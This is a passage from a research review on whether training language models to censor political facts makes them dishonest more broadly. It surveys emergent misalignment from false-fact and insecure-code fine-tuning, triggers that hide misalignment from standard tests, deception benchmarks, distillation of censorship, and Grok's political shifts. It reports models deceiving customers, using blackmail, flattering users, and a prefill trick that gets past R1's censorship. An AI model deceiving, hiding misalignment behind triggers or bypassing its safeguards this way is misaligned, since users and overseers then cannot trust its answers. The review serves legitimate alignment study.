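Suppose that after instructed-false training, the true statements about Brexit average 3, the false ones average 1 and the spread is 2. The surviving belief is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, so the model still represents Leave's victory as true even though it outputs the opposite. If immersive-false training swaps the two averages, the surviving belief is −1, meaning the false account has replaced the true one.

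Among the models with instructed-false training, misalignment on Betley's questions rose with surviving belief. The correlation was 0.96 without the Pluto model, which was left out because it was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. With 11 facts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.85 to 0.99. On a second set of questions, from the UK AI Security Institute, the correlation was 0.77.

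Immersive-false training usually replaced the true belief and caused less misalignment than instructed-false training. On Betley's questions, it caused less misalignment for all 12 facts, though for some the difference was close to zero. The difference was largest for the facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. A false account of basic science may be harder to train into a model, which would leave more of the original belief in place after instructed-false training.

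Screening the data for harmful content would not have caught either version. Llama Guard, a program that detects unsafe text, flagged 2.25% of the instructed-false answers about Brexit, and a judge model flagged 1.25%, the highest rates for any of the seven facts the researchers screened. The same two filters flagged 76% to 99% of the bad medical and financial advice. They flagged little of the Brexit data because an incorrect answer about something like roaming charges is not dangerous. The text also doesn't show whether a model will believe the answer.

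The persona vectors gave higher readings for dishonesty and hallucination on the false answers than on matching sets of true answers. But the readings were about equally high for both kinds of false data, so they did not predict which would do more damage. The two kinds differed in style. A simple classifier could tell them apart by their words 89% of the time, but on a fact it had not seen, its accuracy fell to 60%, not far above guessing.

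### Is disbelief the cause?

The experiment with two framings changed more than belief, so it does not prove that disbelief causes misalignment. The instructed-false answers came from a model playing a deliberate deceiver, and some trace of that character may have remained in the wording after the explicit instructions were removed. If so, the persona account would predict the same result as the disbelief account. The researchers also found that when two models had the same surviving belief, the one with immersive-false training was still less misaligned, so belief alone does not explain the difference.

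Research on implanted beliefs offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make a model accept a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true facts. A persuasive prompt made Llama 3.3 70B apply a false claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Editing specific parts of the model usually failed.

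Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, worked much better. The documents described a world in which the claim was true, with supporting details and consequences. For most claims, the model held its position through four rounds of argument with another model. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe in a different law of gravity used that law in physics problems, but could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text containing it.

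Researchers could use such documents to convince one copy of a model that Remain had won, then train that copy and an unconvinced one on the same instructed false answers. Only the unconvinced copy should become misaligned if the cause is the model's disbelief in the answers, but both should if the cause is the character the answers imply.

The results of *Knowingly Wrong* may also not generalise far. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested only Qwen and Gemma models, without written reasoning, and did not train any model to withhold information, which is a common form of censorship. Their main outcome was the share of misaligned answers, which includes threats, bad advice and hostility as well as lies. The drift in the dishonesty vector suggests that the models also became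 more dishonest, but the paper does not report MASK scores. The direct evidence on honesty comes from experiments with other kinds of bad data.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

A commercial developer would mix any bad examples with a much larger amount of good data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained this way can look safe when it isn't. They mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the eight usual questions both with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, a format that resembles the training data.

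| Model | Plain questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding format, 20% insecure code | Coding format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

As little as 10% good data hid nearly all the misalignment from the standard test. But a coding cue brought it back, and with that cue, reducing the insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's misalignment.

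An everyday topic can also trigger misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a complaint about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a general test of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem either.

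Good data works better when it comes after the bad data than when the two are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations. Misalignment was close to zero on the plain questions and 0.41% with the coding format. The rate with the coding format was much lower than after mixed training, but still about ten times the rate without it.

They also repeated Betley's educational control. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for teaching answered the plain questions normally, as Betley's team had reported. When the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o. A harmless explanation for the bad code may therefore limit misalignment to similar contexts rather than prevent it.

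Training on false facts can produce the same kind of hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on incorrect trivia answers. Every example included an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly but to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". With that instruction in place, the model still gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the questions that were not trivia. The rate was 21.6% when Qwen3-32B, rather than GPT-4.1 itself, had written the training answers. In the model trained on its own answers, replacing the instruction with one to answer trivia correctly eliminated the misalignment.

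### When one rate covers different behaviours

Betley's questions can also miss dishonesty that appears without a trigger. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, hallucination, flattery and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions, excluding any from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts. The controls hardly changed, so the prompts themselves did not cause the effects.

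EMERGE measures how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour a model uses up. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards,

shift = (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now always behaves badly. If a model deceives in 50% of test cases before training, a shift of 0.425 raises the rate to about 71%.

| Model | Average shift over eight behaviours | Shift in deception |
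|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Deception increased in every model and changed more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 datasets. In Gemma 4 31B, it rose sharply while the other behaviours barely changed. These shifts can look larger than they are because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of test cases before fine-tuning, which left less room for an increase.

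Betley's eight questions, the standard test for emergent misalignment, often failed to detect the change, so a model can pass the test and still have become much more deceptive. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on one set of incorrect mathematics produced no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted deception by 0.31. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to those questions at identical rates. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest difference was most often in deception.

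Some models resist the effect, at least under some training methods. Domingues and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, whichever dataset they trained it on, while Qwen3.6-27B changed dramatically in *Knowingly Wrong*. Both teams used LoRA, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, so each training step changed the model more. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their version of LoRA left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary between runs.

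## Does political censorship itself spread into other behaviour?

Some censored models assert things that they represent as false, and training a model on falsehoods it does not believe can misalign it. These findings suggest that teaching a model to deny the killings of June 1989 could also make it less honest about medicine, money or its own work.

Political denials seem to have something in common with other false statements inside the model, which is the first step of this argument. The evidence for this is fairly strong in the larger Qwen3.5 models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on material unrelated to Chinese politics and set each one to wrongly flag 5% of the honest examples in that material. In models with at least 9 billion parameters, two of the four types of probe then flagged 86% to 100% of the clearly false political answers and at most 4% of the truthful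 ones. The evidence on Kimi K3 is more mixed, because two types of probe flagged every false answer but the other two flagged only 43% and 17%.

The evidence for the second step comes from experiments with insecure code, bad advice and invented facts about Brexit or Pluto, so it applies to censorship only by analogy. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they did not study censorship, and point out that training a model to withhold information differs from training it to contradict its beliefs. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model to censor political facts and then measures its honesty on unrelated subjects.

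### Teaching a model to censor Taiwan

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, came closest to testing whether political censorship spreads into other behaviour. They collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored but that three American models did not treat as unsafe. They then added up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture.

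With 30 censored answers in the training mixture (2.9% of the total), the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only ten, it censored 82% of its answers, and this rose to 98.5% when the researchers replaced R1's stock answers with a single fixed refusal.

The effect went beyond Taiwan. The model censored more questions on other subjects that are sensitive in China, and it began to answer some biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out any reasoning first. It had probably picked up this habit from the examples, because R1 leaves its reasoning blank when it censors an answer. A few political examples had changed how the model did unrelated work, although skipping the reasoning isn't dishonest and the answers may still have been correct.

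Scores on general tests changed little. The model got 84.6% on MATH-500 with no censored examples and 81.2% with 30, a difference that chance could explain. It got 81.0% with only one censored example, so chance probably raised the 84.6% score slightly.

Qwen2.5 was a poor choice for studying how censorship spreads, because it already had political controls. The Taiwan examples may have brought out the effects of Alibaba's earlier training of the model on other subjects. Naseh and colleagues also did not test honesty, so their experiment shows only that political training can have side effects.

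### Where the argument could fail

In *R1dacted*, only 2.7% of R1's censored replies were refusals. The other 97.3% were stock statements favourable to China, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found Alibaba's models moving in the same direction. This weakens the objection that censored models may only learn to refuse, which would never require them to contradict what they know. However, many stock statements are slogans or claims about sovereignty, which a model may not represent as false, while the false facts in *Knowingly Wrong* were much more clear-cut.

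Political examples also make up a small part of a commercial model's fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect data, so a small share might have no effect. But Hu and colleagues found lower honesty scores when only 1% of the training data was bad medical advice. The risk would probably be lower if the ordinary data came after the political examples instead of being mixed with them.

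Censorship might also stay tied to its topic and language. When Naseh and colleagues translated prompts that R1 had censored in English, it censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They also got full answers to 97.86% of the prompts by starting R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", though this sometimes took several repetitions. Censorship that is so easy to bypass looks more like a narrow behaviour than a broad change in the model.

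Models seem to represent some kinds of lying separately from others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on several kinds of true and false statements failed to detect lies told to flatter the user. This separation was greater in chat models than in models without assistant training. Political censorship is probably less separate, since Hollinsworth's probes detected it without being trained on political examples. But a shared internal signal doesn't mean a model that lies about Xinjiang will lie more often about medicine. If dishonesty spreads, it may appear only in contexts that resemble the political examples, much as the poisoned fish recipes led to bad answers about a fishing trip.

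A model might instead believe the official account. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found less misalignment when the false fact came with a coherent story, and Chinese state media supply a very detailed one. Such a model would be wrong about 1989, but it would not be saying something it knew to be false, so it would have no such behaviour to generalise. The probe results make this belief less likely in the larger Qwen3.5 models than in the smallest one.

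Nadaf argues that what spreads depends on the intent a model infers from its training data. If so, political examples may do a different kind of harm from insecure code, because someone who repeats the official line may seem obedient, not malicious. An obedient speaker might give safe medical advice and still lie to protect an employer. Tests for praise of Nazis or plans to seize power would then miss the change, and MASK, which pressures models to lie for somebody, would be more likely to find it.

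### What released models can tell us

If censorship made models broadly dishonest, Chinese models should lie more than otherwise similar models on subjects unrelated to politics. Published honesty scores can't show whether they do, because the models also differ in size, training data and other fine-tuning. These differences also confound comparisons of capability.

Models differ widely even without considering nationality. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as agents with an incentive to deceive customers. The test first checked that each model knew what the customer was entitled to, so that ignorance would not count as lying. Some models rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, while others did so in several types of business. With so much variation, the average for a few Chinese models could easily be high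 or low for reasons unrelated to censorship.

Hallucination rates are even less suitable. They measure how often a model makes things up, usually because it lacks a fact and guesses. A developer can lower the rate by training the model to say "I don't know" more often, without reducing how often it states falsehoods when it has learned the correct answer.

The same study also tried to change how often models lied. Training for honesty made them lie less often, but none of the rewards that favoured the business increased lying by more than chance would explain. Fine-tuning that graded models on deception made some of their lies more successful but did not make them lie more often under the incentive. These results are some evidence that dishonesty does not increase as readily as the Brexit experiment might suggest. However, the training used rewards in a sales-like setting, whereas political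 fine-tuning may give a model thousands of examples to copy.

Running MASK on both R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776 would be more informative than comparing models by country. A higher honesty score for R1 1776 would be consistent with censorship having made R1 less honest, but it wouldn't prove it, because training on 40,000 factual answers might make any model more honest. General honesty training may also affect political answers. Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty training unrelated to politics made political answers more truthful, though so did training on ordinary chat examples.

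### Does censorship pass to a distilled model?

Distillation is another way to test whether censorship affects the rest of a model's behaviour. If a student model becomes censored after training only on its teacher's answers about cooking or finance, those answers must contain some trace of the teacher's censorship.

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found no such trace. They work at CTGT, a company that builds custom models for regulated industries. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, then tested both models on 152 matched pairs of questions. One pair covered the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship.

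On the 76 political pairs, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese question than on the matching question. The gap was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS and −1.4 for the version distilled from DeepSeek. The other 76 pairs concerned economic events, such as frozen deposits at banks in Henan. Across all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32 points, and the gaps for the original and distilled versions of GPT-OSS were all between 2.6 and 3.9. CTGT ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so no outside filter could have affected the result.

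CTGT's experiment tested whether GPT-OSS, an American model that never had DeepSeek's censorship, would acquire it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, misreads the result as evidence that censorship is easy to remove. Albergotti does note that CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

The student was also trained on very little data. According to cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, it learned from the 100 tokens after each correction of its reasoning. A reader quotes CTGT as saying there were 176 such examples, which would come to about 17,600 tokens. None of the examples concerned sensitive Chinese subjects. Several readers therefore thought the result obvious, but CTGT chose unrelated data to test whether censorship could pass through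 it.

DeepSeek's own distilled models were trained on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. Despite earlier reports of inherited censorship in these models, Naseh and colleagues found very little. Of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, each of the six distilled models censored 0.15% to 0.30%, or about 15 to 30 prompts. Most of these were about Tiananmen Square. The training data may have included a few censored examples.

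The studies measured different things, so censorship can look almost absent in one test and very common in another. Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock answers to English questions. They would not have counted an answer that used reasoning and new wording to reach the party's position. Frank tested one of the small distilled models in Chinese and found party framing in most of its replies.

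In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy describes a student model that did pick up censorship from apparently unrelated data. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, and the student was Meta's Llama 3.2 3B before any assistant training. Conmy had Qwen answer 20,000 general prompts, used a classifier to remove anything sensitive about China, which was only four examples, and fine-tuned Llama on the rest. He then tested the student on Casademunt's 90 questions and measured how many of the documented facts it denied.

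| Teacher | Student's starting model | Training data | Censorship in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Finance, reportedly 176 examples | No measurable change |
| DeepSeek R1 | Six Qwen and Llama models | About 800,000 examples | 0.15–0.30% of prompts that R1 censored |
| DeepSeek R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 on Taiwan | 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan |
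| Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.2 3B | 20,000 general answers, filtered for China | Denied about 35% of facts |

Without assistant training, Llama denied only about 1% of the facts, but that baseline may make the effect look too large. Such a model may ramble instead of answering the question, and so deny very little. Learning to answer confidently may also lead it to contradict facts it doesn't know. Still, adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from Google's Gemma reduced the rate to about 5%, while adding the same prompts with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%, slightly above Qwen's own rate of about 44%.

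The starting model could explain much of the difference from CTGT's result. GPT-OSS was already an assistant with its own way of answering questions about China, and a little finance training did not push it to change those answers. Conmy's Llama learned how an assistant behaves entirely from Qwen. It was also trained on far more of its teacher's writing, on many more subjects. General political questions may have remained in the data and taught it to side with governments, which Conmy says others are investigating.

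The student might also have learned to identify itself as Qwen and then imitated the behaviour it associated with Chinese models. Conmy tested a similar explanation for a different trait, Gemma's tendency to express distress, which he had transferred to another model. The trait survived after he removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. He does not report the same test for censorship.

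Another possible route is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. For example, a model can start to like owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that likes them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, which would explain CTGT's result but not Conmy's. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the two need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. The students in those experiments, like Conmy's, had no assistant training.

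Transfer also depends on the teacher and student models. In *Imprinting* (2026), versions of Qwen3-32B passed on their attitude to causing harm, along with academic skills, to all three students tested, while versions of a Mistral model did so less reliably. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports more generally that removing training examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to keep the trait out of the trained model.

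These results suggest that a model's political behaviour may not be completely separate from its ordinary answers. But they concern only the inheritance of censorship, and nobody has checked whether Conmy's student model also became less honest about other subjects.

### Two parallel cases

Most assistants also learn what to say about themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) tested how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences, using about 40 conversations with each. In each conversation, the model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described what its thinking had been like. Models that denied having preferences at the start denied having experiences at the end in 52% to 63% of conversations, compared with 10% to 16% for other models.

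DeTure argues that a model taught to misrepresent its own states cannot be trusted about anything else. This reasoning has the same gap as the argument about political censorship. The study measured only denials about the model's inner life, so it can't show that denial spreads to other subjects. The link between the first and last answers may reflect differences between models, since some of the Qwen3.5 models gave such denials in both answers in 82% to 95% of conversations.

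The truth is also much harder to establish. Soldiers killed people in Beijing in 1989, but nobody knows whether a language model has experiences, so a model that denies having them may be correct. The final question came with a summary of research on introspection in AI, which may have encouraged models to claim experiences. DeTure also credits Claude as a co-author, although Claude models were among those tested.

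*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) studied the reverse, whether training on a harmless subject affects a model's politics. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than 100 examples for each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

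Both copies changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. The original model rated its support for American immigration enforcement at 5 out of 9, while both copies often gave 0. The copies also occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always gave 9. When asked to explain a score of 1, one copy replied once that marriage equality was a basic human right and another time that it had meant to say 9.

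Terry suggests that the training may have damaged the models' coherence, or taught them to state opinions where the original would have claimed to have none. He did not train a copy on an unrelated preference, such as favourite colours, so the experiment can't separate these explanations from an effect of sport. A study of censorship could have the same flaw. If a model changed after learning the party line on Taiwan, the cause might be the falsehoods or just fine-tuning on a narrow set of political questions.

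### A direct test

A direct test would start with one model that has no Chinese political controls, has learned the relevant facts, and is known to be susceptible to emergent misalignment. Google's Gemma 4 31B is a good candidate, since Villegas-Suarez et al. and Domingues et al. both found that narrow training could misalign it. A negative result with Gemma would mean more than one with Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed no matter what it was trained on.

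The researchers would write perhaps 2,000 questions about subjects censored in China and use a probe to keep only the questions whose correct answers the model already represents as true. They would then prepare four sets of answers to these questions and fine-tune separate copies of the model on each set.

| Training answers | Reply to a question about whether soldiers killed protesters in June 1989 |
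|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to discuss the subject and suggests another |
| Instructed denial | States that they did not, written by a model told to deny it |
| Coherent official account | Denies it as part of a detailed and consistent history |
| True answer | States that they did and gives the evidence |

The copy trained on true answers controls for the effect of political training in general. If it changes as much as the others, falsehood is not the cause. The answers in all four sets should be similar in length, because *An Emergent Mirage* found that length differences can produce misleading results.

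Each set would make up 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the training data, and the rest would be ordinary conversations. Training three copies of each version would take 48 runs, plus three on ordinary conversations alone. A small research group could afford this. Conmy paid about $30 to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 20,000 answers, so 51 runs of that size would cost roughly $1,500, though a 31-billion-parameter model would cost more.

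Before testing for side effects, the researchers would use Casademunt's 90 questions to confirm that each copy had learned its intended behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends this check for any model trained as a test case, along with checks that the model keeps its general ability and still writes naturally. General tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding would show whether a copy had become dishonest or just worse at answering questions.

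MASK and the deception questions in EMERGE, with any political items removed, would measure honesty on other topics. If the original model lied in 40% of cases, a test would need about 1,500 questions per version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. The researchers should avoid tests that the original model already fails. Conmy found that Gemma 4 31B used blackmail in almost every run of one well-known scenario, which leaves little room to detect an increase.

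The researchers would then repeat the tests with cues from the political training, such as questions in Chinese, a client in Tibet or a request in the style of an official document. If the copies trained on denials lied more only when a cue was present, ordinary honesty tests could miss the damage in commercial models. If they lied more without a cue, even when denials made up only 1% of the data, developers would have good reason to worry about political fine-tuning. If the copies trained on refusals stayed honest, China's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions could be pushing developers towards training models on denials, which would be more harmful.

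## What do political controls outside China show?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Chinese models, so it can't show whether the harms are specific to Chinese censorship or would follow from any political line a developer imposes. Russian chatbots, Elon Musk's Grok and American rules for government AI offer some comparison, but they reveal much more about models' answers than about their capabilities.

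### Russian models and the home audience

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia. They asked each one to "tell me about" 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and military figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals.

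Noels and colleagues conclude that suppression mainly follows the developer's home audience. The pattern is clearest in the two Russian models, GigaChat from the bank Sberbank and YandexGPT from the internet company Yandex. Both refused most often when questions were in Russian, and most often when they were about people born in Russia. Both often gave the same stock refusal for different people, which suggests a filter outside the model. YandexGPT also refused in many other wordings, which probably came from its training. It refused some questions about non-Russians too. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, it replied only that many websites had information on the topic, and linked to Yandex.

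The pattern is weaker elsewhere. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people born in China, but both refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. Baidu's chatbot seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left information out. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. That could be a home-audience effect, or it could reflect an American company's caution about American elections and scandals, not government pressure.

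The results on omissions are less reliable. A model counted as omitting a fact if it left out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Only nine of the 57 Chinese-born figures had an accusation of a crime that met this threshold, so one answer could change a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were Western, so the facts that counted were mostly those that Western models mentioned.

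Models from developers outside Russia can also be evasive in Russian. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Noels and colleagues tested neither capability nor honesty, so their Russian results concern only what the models withhold.

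### The same request in a different country

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave a detailed plan when a user asked for help organising a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The example comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 72 lawful, peaceful political requests covering 18 topics. Each request had three versions, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Half asked for help organising other people, and half for solo work such as writing a statement. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

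| Models | Chinese cities | Cities in a foreign democracy | Invented cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The American models also refused more often when the cities were Chinese, which Chinese regulation cannot directly explain. They may have learned to do so from text shaped by the Chinese state, or they may treat organising a protest in Beijing as dangerous for the user. If the same effect is equally large in Chinese models, it accounts for about 23 points of their 62-point gap, leaving 39 for other causes. The foreign cities were all in democracies, so the experiment can't show whether the models would also refuse more requests about Moscow or Tehran.

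Refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests for solo work supporting it. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The American models showed a smaller version of this pattern, refusing 15% of organising requests and 0.5% of the rest.

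Comparing whole groups of models was less informative. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. The gap was 18 points larger for the political requests, but randomly relabelling the eight models as Chinese or American produced a difference that large 24% of the time. The difference disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini.

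Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, adapted sensitive prompts to six countries, including the United States, France and Israel, and concluded that most of the seven models they tested censor to some degree. But they asked the models whether they could answer questions about a topic and counted any refusal as censorship, although a model could also refuse out of general caution. Neither study included a Russian model.

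### Grok and its owner

Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, answers users on his social network X. In 2025 its political behaviour changed several times within days, apparently because of changes to its instructions and the software around it.

In May, Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to questions on various topics. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's replies included the claim that its system prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, though a model's account of its own instructions is unreliable. Grok appeared to work normally the next day.

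On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, Musk had promoted an update that would "significantly" improve its responses, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. xAI blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot" in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had been active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. The headline of The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* calls the code "maximally based", slang for defiantly not caring whom one offends.

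xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model". Outsiders cannot check this, and The Blaze reports that Grok's account had first promised to retrain the model. But a fault in the surrounding code would fit how suddenly the behaviour started and stopped.

When asked for its opinion, Grok 4, released the same month, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. According to xAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it should match its company's. If so, a model can adopt its owner's views without being told to. xAI responded by telling Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis". Another line in Grok 4's system prompt, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), lets it ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

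A changed instruction is much weaker evidence about training than a fine-tuning experiment. It leaves the model's parameters as they were, so removing it should restore the old behaviour. Betley's fine-tuned GPT-4o also praised Nazis, but no instruction or extremist post prompted it to. It did so because training on insecure code had changed the model. If xAI's explanation is right, the July posts are not a case of emergent misalignment. The May episode does suggest that a political instruction can spoil unrelated answers.

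*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek's insecure code with Grok's claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus, and concludes that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. That may be true, but nobody has established that an imposed ideology caused either result.

### Later measurements of Grok

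Timoneda tested Grok and five other systems in 7,500 scripted conversations, in which the user's political views emerged over several messages before the test question. Judge models scored each answer on climate change from 0 to 10, where 10 matched the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when the user had revealed no views, but 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical. In 22% to 31% of its answers to sceptics, it agreed outright that the warming was mostly natural. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged at least 9.8 even with the strongest sceptics.

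Grok's answers to sceptics were less truthful, perhaps because of flattery. Ignorance can't be the reason, since Grok gave the consensus view to users who had revealed nothing. All six systems moved towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and Grok moved the most. xAI may have done less than other developers to stop this tendency from affecting answers to scientific questions. But Grok did not flatter everyone, since it condemned Nazism even to users who sympathised with it, and its answers on abortion moved towards the views of conservatives but not liberals.

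The one-sidedness on abortion was new. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 that used the same scripts. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. In July, Grok 4.3's answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 for liberals at each stage of questioning, and 0.83 for strong conservatives at the last stage. These averages cover only a minority of answers, because both versions usually declined to take a position. If every refusal is scored as 5, the overall average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda points out that the data can't show whether xAI intended the change.

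### The American rules on neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing policies to comply by March 2026. The order covers government purchases, not chatbots for the public, and unlike the Chinese standard it sets no pass rates.

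Supporters can point to real distortions. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam, and criticised particular laws and movements instead. A developer could remove that difference without making the model say anything false.

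Critics can reply that the order is itself ideological. The only "dogma" it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, in which it includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarises research on unconscious bias might therefore look partisan to a buyer. China's Interim Measures also require accuracy alongside approved values, and they too leave open what happens when the two conflict. A company that wants government contracts may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers rather than maintain two.

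The two American principles can conflict even when everyone acts in good faith. Phan and colleagues cite a finding by Fulay and colleagues that training models to be truthful made them lean left. A developer who then corrected the lean might make the models less truthful.

To measure the order's effect on capability or honesty, researchers would have to test the same model before and after its developer changed it to comply. Neither Timoneda nor Phan and colleagues did this, so their results don't measure that effect.

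### Training a model to be even-handed

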